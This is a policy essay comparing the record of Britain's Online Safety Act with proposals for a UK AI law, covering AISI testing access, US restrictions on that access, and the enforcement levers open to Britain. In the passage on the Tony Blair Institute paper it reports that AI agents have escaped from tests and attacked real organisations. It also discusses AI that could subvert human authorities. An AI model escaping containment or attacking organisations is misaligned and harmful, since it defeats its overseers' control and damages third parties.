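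A trade deal could also restrict British regulators. In *Our children's online safety shouldn't depend on a deal with Donald Trump*, Tom Wills, who runs the campaign group Trade Justice Movement, warns that Trump has pushed other countries to accept rules protecting companies' software and algorithms from government scrutiny. If a deal with Britain included them, the US could challenge Ofcom's demands for information about how a platform works. Wills accepts that a challenge might fail, but thinks the threat of a dispute would put pressure on ministers. The two governments have not published a text, so his warning is a forecast. Such rules would matter a lot for AI, because a regulator can't check a model's safeguards without looking at the software.

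### Do the unpaid fines matter?

Ofcom's leaders say that collecting fines is a poor measure of success. Dawes called changed behaviour "the real test" of the Act. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, made the same argument to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. He said that X had changed and that even Meta was cooperating while suing Ofcom.

There is evidence that Ofcom's enforcement changes how services behave. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) announced a £730,000 fine for the pornography site Xgroovy, which was introducing age checks at the same time. Mondaq reports that several file-sharing services have started comparing uploads with databases of known child abuse images or have blocked UK users, and that Ofcom credits its enforcement programme for this. The Act is meant to protect people in the UK, and age checks do that whether or not the site's owner pays the fine.

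But about half of the companies that Dawes counts as successes left the UK instead of becoming safer. She told LBC that four had left, four had introduced protections and one had done both. Leaving protects most British children from a site, although some will use a VPN to reach it. A company can also easily return, as Griffiths acknowledged when he asked for orders against sites that have already blocked UK users.

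Unpaid fines also weaken the deterrent for other companies. A site can ignore Ofcom for a year, keep its British revenue, and then block UK users and pay nothing. Ofcom is right about what has happened to most of the companies it fined, but that doesn't show why others should comply before Ofcom reaches them. Letting Ofcom disrupt a business for non-payment alone, as Griffiths suggests, would answer much of this objection.

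### Would AI developers keep their models out of Britain?

An AI developer can also respond to a British law by not offering its models in Britain. Ministers worry about this because Britain depends on American and Chinese models. The government's own cyber security teams used frontier AI to find and fix more than 400 flaws in public sector IT systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The best evidence on withheld models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared UK and EU release dates with those in the US and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. Companies delayed or withheld about 26 of the releases (7 percent) in the UK and about 41 (11 percent) in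 the EU.

The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases they found mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. The main regulatory cause was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, and the researchers suggest that the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

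The report found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them, so the finding is weak evidence about what a British AI law would do. John Lidiard, one of the report's authors, draws the more modest conclusion that policymakers should consider delays when they design AI rules (Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

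The percentages also give minor updates the same weight as major new models. Britain never had to wait for the model then ranked highest on a leading index of AI capabilities. Meta withheld or delayed about 15 percent of its releases in the UK, roughly twice the overall rate, so its choices account for a good part of the total. Delays became less common over time, and the researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

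The report also has not been formally peer reviewed, it leaves out Chinese developers, and companies may blame regulation for delays that would have happened anyway. Still, the record suggests that developers want British customers enough to accept a fair amount of regulation. A requirement to let AISI test a model before its British release would probably delay some releases without driving the main developers away.

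### When Washington blocked British testing

The GovAI researchers thought that American national security policy might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-US nationals, including foreign employees of American companies, from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. On 26 June it said the government had let it release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. The government lifted the directive less than three weeks after issuing it (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Britain had lobbied for an exemption, but reports suggested that Washington would not grant one (Chandler, *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*, 2026).

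The next dispute was over Anthropic's decision not to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before releasing it on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and that British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism (TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to the model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it.

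Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports an American official's explanation that the companies are American and that the policy applies to every new frontier model. The Politico report came as the two companies launched several new models on 22 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

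The White House reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. He did not promise the access would last. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

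A British law would not have solved the September problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of supplying a model in the UK, but Anthropic was supplying Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. If Britain had ordered Anthropic to hand over the model anyway, the company would have had to choose between the two governments and would almost certainly have followed the American one.

### What Britain could enforce alone

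Britain could enforce several duties on AI developers without help from abroad, but each has a different weakness.

| Duty | How Britain could enforce it | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pass safety tests before selling a model in the UK | Ban the sale, and fine companies that have UK assets | Sell it elsewhere |
| Meet safety terms in government contracts | End the contract | Turn the work down |
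| Support incident reporting by hospitals, power companies and other essential services | Regulate the British operator, which can put the terms in its contract | Refuse the terms and lose the customer |
| Answer questions and admit inspectors in the UK | Use British courts, fines on UK assets and prosecution of managers who are in the country | Move staff and records abroad |

Conditions on sale reach the most users, and the UK can enforce a sales ban without a foreign court. But a sales ban doesn't stop the harm, whereas a geo-block on a pornography site mostly does. If a developer withdraws a model that is good at hacking from the UK, criminals elsewhere can still use it against a British hospital, while the hospital's defenders lose access to it. An AI regulator therefore usually couldn't count a company's departure as a success, as Ofcom can.

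Ministers could use procurement immediately, because departments can require testing and incident reporting in their next AI contracts without an Act of Parliament. This would cover only the models that government buys, though suppliers might find it easier to offer the same terms to everyone. Duties on essential services reach further into the private sector. They put the legal risk on a British operator that can't leave the UK, as the cyber security bill now in Parliament does.

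A regulator would have the most direct power over a developer through the developer's British offices. It could demand documents, interview staff and protect those who report problems. The regulator would learn much more about a company with a large research team in London than about one with only a sales office. If these powers were too burdensome, companies might put fewer researchers in Britain, which ministers would want to avoid.

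Britain would need other governments' agreement to enforce duties about what happens inside foreign laboratories. It can't inspect a data centre in Texas to see whether a company has contained its agents, or find out how a developer in California uses a model it never releases. It also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous open-weight model. A British court could order internet providers to block the download page, but the model would soon be available from other sites.

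Testing before release falls between the two groups, because Britain can require it only for models a developer wants to sell there. For other models, an agreement with the US government would probably help AISI more than a British statute, if it specified when the institute would get each model and on what grounds the US could refuse.

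## How do current proposals for a UK AI law compare with this record?

By December 2026 at least five proposals for a British AI law were in circulation, none from the government. Two were private members' bills, which backbenchers introduce and seldom pass without ministers' support. A think tank had proposed a narrow law on frontier AI, and two parliamentary committees wanted a broader one. Most would repeat at least one of the Online Safety Act's problems, though not always the same problem.

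### Two private members' bills

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It lapsed with the 2024 election, and he reintroduced it in 2025. The bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps in the law and accredit independent auditors. Companies would have to label AI products, appoint an AI officer, and give the Authority a record of the third-party data and copyright material they used in training.

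The bill's original text has only nine clauses because it leaves almost everything to ministers. The Secretary of State must create the Authority by regulations, but the bill sets no deadline. A later minister could also use regulations to change the Authority's functions or abolish it, after a consultation and with the approval of both Houses. Rules on AI officers and training records that created no offence, fee or penalty could take effect without a vote unless one House objected. The Online Safety Act also gives ministers broad powers, but it doesn't let them abolish Ofcom.

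The bill's scope is also wide. Unless ministers amended the duty, any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would need an AI officer, including a hairdresser whose website uses a chatbot to answer booking questions. The rule on training records would reopen the copyright dispute that held up the Data (Use and Access) Bill. A short bill can pass quickly, but if this one had passed in 2024, companies would have learned little about their obligations until ministers made the regulations.

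Supporters see these measures as a way to end years of waiting. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer arguing for them cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society and had called the government's approach chronically insufficient and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). An Authority with a legal duty to look for gaps might have pressed ministers about the chatbot gap before the Grok scandal, although Ofcom had already explained it in public.

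The other bill would ban artificial superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. Ministers could monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that might help someone build such a system. The bill also calls on the UK to lead an international coalition for a global ban.

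Sobel defines superintelligence by its effects, which avoids an argument about what intelligence is. But nobody can test whether a system has these abilities until someone has built it, so the proposal would rely mainly on its controls on precursors. Its reach would then depend heavily on which chips, data centres or models ministers treated as precursors. The definition might also cover systems that few people would call superintelligent, such as a model that could take police control rooms offline across the country.

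More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back the proposed superintelligence ban, and the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The Commons listed the bill for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on Friday 13 November. MPs consider private members' bills on only a few Fridays each session, and most of these bills run out of time if they lack government support. Mondaq expected this one to get little further. The measures that 10 Downing Street announced on 1 December did not include a ban.

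### The case for a narrow law

The fullest plan for a narrow law is the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper that drew on people from industry, universities and civil society. According to press reports, the AI bill the government was then drafting would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and put AISI at arm's length from ministers.

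The institute wanted to limit such a bill to well-funded developers of highly capable systems, who would have to manage their risks and report on them. Smaller developers would be exempt at first. The institute suggested calling it a "frontier-AI safety bill" because "AI bill" implied a much broader law. The narrower name might have helped prevent additions, given how many complaints the title "Online Safety Bill" could cover.

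AISI would get a legal basis and independence but would not become a regulator, because the institute thought that would damage the trust AISI had built as a technical body. The statute would leave out most technical details, such as thresholds, access to models and the format of reports. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay within them. The institute called these promises sensible but didn't want Parliament to copy them into an Act, since not all of them would translate easily into law.

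This design is close to the Online Safety Act's, which set out duties in outline and left the detail for later. The biggest difference is that the Act gave enforcement to an existing regulator. The institute found disagreement about whether to create a frontier AI regulator soon or leave it to a separate bill, possibly with interim powers for ministers. If Parliament chose to wait, nobody would enforce the new duties in the meantime unless a minister did.

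Parts of the paper are now out of date. In September 2024, the institute wrote that frontier systems posed limited cyber, biological and national security risks and urged the government not to rush, which was reasonable at the time. Since then, AI agents have escaped from tests and attacked real organisations, and the bill that ministers were drafting has not appeared.

### What the two committees want

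The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, proposed the broadest law. It published its report on 14 September 2026 after a 14-month inquiry. Much of its evidence concerned AI that organisations already use, including tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason.

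The human rights committee wants one AI law for every sector, with heavier duties for riskier systems. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, everyone in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. The requirements would depend on a company's role and the seriousness of the risk. A single independent regulator would write codes of practice and impose sanctions.

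The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes that Parliament ban some uses of AI outright. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists subliminal techniques, attempts to infer people's emotions, the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data, and developing very powerful systems such as superintelligence. A public consultation would settle the details, which suggests the committee recognised that these uses would be hard to define in advance.

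The government had two months, until 14 November, to respond to the report. Its main AI announcement since then, made by Downing Street on 1 December, included neither the bill nor the regulator that the committee had asked for.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee worked much faster. It opened its inquiry on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees and questioned four leading AI companies, AISI and officials later that day, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It agreed its report four weeks later.

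Five of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's ten gaps are about what the state can find out. No law guarantees access to models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, safety evidence before release or reports of incidents, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Three are about control. No regulator can halt an unsafe model, limit how companies train and use models internally, or prevent the release of weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. The last two are the lack of a definition of acceptable risk and people's weak routes to compensation.

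Ofcom already has some equivalent powers over social media. It can demand information and, under section 104 of the Online Safety Act, require a report from an outside expert, but companies don't need its permission to launch a social network. The committee's proposed regulator would be considerably stronger. SCL reports that the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the company couldn't control.

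The committee wants this AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Like the Tony Blair Institute, it proposes keeping AISI separate from the regulator. AISI would supply the technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the regulator would enforce those decisions.

### What the government says

Ministers have kept the possibility of a law open without proposing one. On 23 September 2026, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese reported that Narayan said soon afterwards that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, relying on the copyright argument that lawyers disputed.

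Narayan sounded more willing to legislate in an October speech. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that he said "We will use every power at our disposal" and promised laws "wherever necessary". He also told companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. The planned measures were smaller. The government would build on two pilot schemes that use frontier AI to find flaws in its own systems. It would also consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses.

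Nuala Polo, who leads the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on UK policy, pointed out that ministers had promised only to consider, explore or look at each legal change. She objected that the plans gave regulators no extra powers, set no dates and required nothing of the companies that build AI. In her view, the duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services that had been attacked. Ministers partly answered her with the AI clause in the cyber bill, but the clause's details depend on later regulations.

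The government's case against a general AI law is partly about speed. A government witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "static forms of regulation" may not suit where the technology is going. The witness preferred initiatives such as the AI Growth Lab, which is meant to let rules adapt over time. The Online Safety Act supports this argument only in part, because its definitions of services dated quickly but its broad duties did not.

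Andy Burnham's position, which he set out to senior MPs on 30 November, is closer to the business committee's than it first appears. He wants international agreement on four safeguards:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

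The middle two match gaps on the committee's list almost exactly, and the first is close to its demands for containment and a power to stop. Burnham differs from the committee mainly in the instrument he would use. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, he wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November 2027. AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

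### The proposals side by side

The government has no bill to compare, so the table covers the five proposals for a law.

| Question | Holmes | Tony Blair Institute | Sobel | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what does it cover? | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI | Well-funded developers of the most capable systems | AI that could overpower UK authorities, and its precursors | All AI, with duties that rise with risk | Mainly developers of designated high-risk systems |
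| What does the statute fix? | An authority and its principles, which ministers can change | AISI's independence and basic duties to manage and report risk | A ban | Banned uses, levels of risk and due diligence | A regulator with powers to intervene, and a duty to prevent harm |
| Who writes the detail, and by when? | Ministers, with no deadline | Departments, regulators and experts, in stages | Ministers, for precursors | A new regulator, through codes | Ministers set the limits, after a bill in the next session |
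| Who sets the acceptable risk? | Nobody in particular | Mostly the bodies that write the thresholds | Parliament | Parliament for banned uses, after public consultation | Ministers, using AISI's evidence |
| What applies before the detail exists? | Existing law | Existing law, perhaps with interim powers for ministers | The ban | Existing law | Existing law and voluntary testing |
| Who can stop a model? | Nobody, unless regulations provide for it | Nobody at first, unless ministers get interim powers | Ministers, by restricting precursors | A new regulator, through sanctions and prior approval | A new regulator, including during training |

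The proposals are weakest on what applies before detailed rules exist, and most could leave a gap like the one before Ofcom's first codes. Sobel's ban would be the exception, but it covers only one danger. The table's only other suggestion for filling the gap is the interim powers that the Tony Blair Institute raised, which would give ministers the kind of open-ended authority that critics objected to in April 2026.

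Holmes's bill and the main recommendations of the two committees also set no date for the duties to begin, whereas the EU set one for AI developers.

### A narrow law or a broad one?

The best argument for a narrow law is that a regulator could administer it. A frontier AI law would apply to a few large developers, far fewer than the number of companies Ofcom has to supervise. The regulator could specialise in one kind of expertise, such as testing whether a model can break into computer networks. The Tony Blair Institute argued that sector regulators understand AI in their own fields better than any central body would.

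Some regulators' evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights supports this. Several said a lack of resources, more than a lack of legal powers, was their greatest obstacle, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. The Information Commissioner's Office said AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". If these regulators are right, the government could solve much of the problem with more funding. In 2024 the institute noted that ministers had allocated £10 million to prepare existing regulators for AI, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade.

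A narrow bill would probably also meet less resistance from the companies it covers. OpenAI has called for mandatory safety rules that focus on the largest developers, with independent assessments and conditions for slowing or stopping development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed similar principles in November. TechRadar's *British lawmakers are finally getting serious about AI regulation* notes that OpenAI would benefit from such rules, because rich companies can absorb the cost of testing more easily than their competitors. A high threshold would reduce that advantage by exempting most small companies, although a developer just above it would still be at a disadvantage.

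The best argument for a broad law is that much of the harm is already happening, and most of it doesn't require a frontier model. A law about biological weapons would not help a worker whom a faulty program flags for dismissal. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* also criticises existing law for putting responsibility on users instead of designers. A frontier law would only partly address this, because it would cover a handful of developers and leave the rules for the rest of the supply chain unchanged.

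Supporters of a broad law can also doubt that a second bill would ever arrive. The Tony Blair Institute accepted that a frontier bill would be only a first step and asked for a clear timetable for the rest. More than two years later, ministers still haven't taken that first step. The institute itself pointed out that the government meant to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent but never did. Campaigners who remember how long the online safety bill took have good reason to demand everything at once.

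But that reasoning helped make the Online Safety Bill long and complicated. The Joint Committee's law would need risk categories for all of AI, codes for those categories and a consultation on what to ban. Preparing all this would probably take longer than Ofcom's first codes did.

A narrow law therefore has a better chance of taking effect while it is still useful, though a broad one would address more of the harms already visible. The two problems require different expertise and have different victims, so there is little reason to make one wait for the other. The Joint Committee has shown that the need is real, but its evidence is a weaker argument for putting everything in one bill.

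The business committee's plan falls between the two. Its regulator would deal mainly with high-risk systems, so it would cover few companies. But the ten gaps it identifies include compensation for individuals and responsibility across supply chains, and its wider strategy includes a digital rights framework and new criminal offences. If ministers put all of that into one bill, it would cover almost as many subjects as the Joint Committee's.

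### Who should decide how much risk is too much?

The business committee wants ministers to do this job because they are accountable to the public. According to SCL, the committee thinks companies, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits, what evidence the limits rest on, how to challenge them, and who acts when a company breaches them. Ministers would find it hard to argue that companies should settle those questions themselves.

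But ministers may find it very hard to choose a number. A minister who calls a one-in-a-million annual chance of disaster acceptable will have to defend that figure after any accident, so ministers will be tempted to leave the limit vague or unpublished. Ministers also change often, as they did during the work on online safety, and a developer would want to know whether a limit would outlast the minister who set it.

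Under the Tony Blair Institute's plan, regulators and expert bodies would write the thresholds and could revise them as testing improved, with less pressure from the news. But Ofcom's experience suggests a weakness in this approach, since it has been most cautious where Parliament left its duties broad. An AI regulator that had to decide what counts as an intolerable risk without guidance from Parliament would probably be even more cautious.

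Sobel's bill has Parliament decide the question itself, for one risk. A ban needs no safe harbour that could become a ceiling on what companies do, and no minister could relax it without another Act unless the bill allowed it. A ban works best if Parliament can describe clearly what it forbids. A court would struggle to decide whether an unfinished model could one day overpower human authorities, but it could much more easily decide whether a company had trained a model above a fixed amount of compute without permission. The ban's supporters would therefore gain from writing at least some of the precursors into the bill.

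The government and the business committee are far apart on the separate question of a power to stop a model. The government has rejected an emergency "kill switch", and Mondaq argues that one could work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. That is true of a model running in Texas, but much less true of a service running in a British data centre, because a regulator could order the owner to shut it down without asking another country. The committee's power to suspend services would therefore be useful, even though it would not affect copies abroad.

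### A British law first, or an international agreement?

The government has a serious argument for starting with the G20, because Britain can't enforce rules inside foreign laboratories on its own. Computer Weekly reported that Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that his company doesn't build separate models for different countries, and that Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said fragmented rules were the bigger problem. A common standard could govern how models are trained, which a British statute mostly can't.

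Britain also has some international influence. AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. But an international standard would need American agreement to be effective, and the US president has dismissed international guardrails.

The business committee wants both an international agreement and domestic safeguards, and insists that work on the agreement must not delay the safeguards. It wants ministers to publish, within three months of its report, their objectives for the G20 presidency, including their priorities on access to models, incident reporting and high-risk releases. Publication would at least show whether there is any detail behind Burnham's four safeguards.

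A compact between governments doesn't normally bind companies until each country puts it into its own law. Even after complete success in Manchester, Britain would therefore need a statute to enforce the safeguards against developers. Ministers could start drafting before the compact is agreed, because the three areas where Burnham and the committee already agree (human control, incident reporting and independent checks) are the most likely contents of both the compact and the statute.

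The two timetables are also closer than the argument suggests, because the next session is unlikely to begin much before the summit. What officials do in the meantime matters more. If they draft a bill and consult on it during 2027, ministers could introduce it soon after the summit and adjust it to whatever the G20 agreed. If they start only after the summit, Britain could repeat the long delay between the online safety White Paper and the draft bill.
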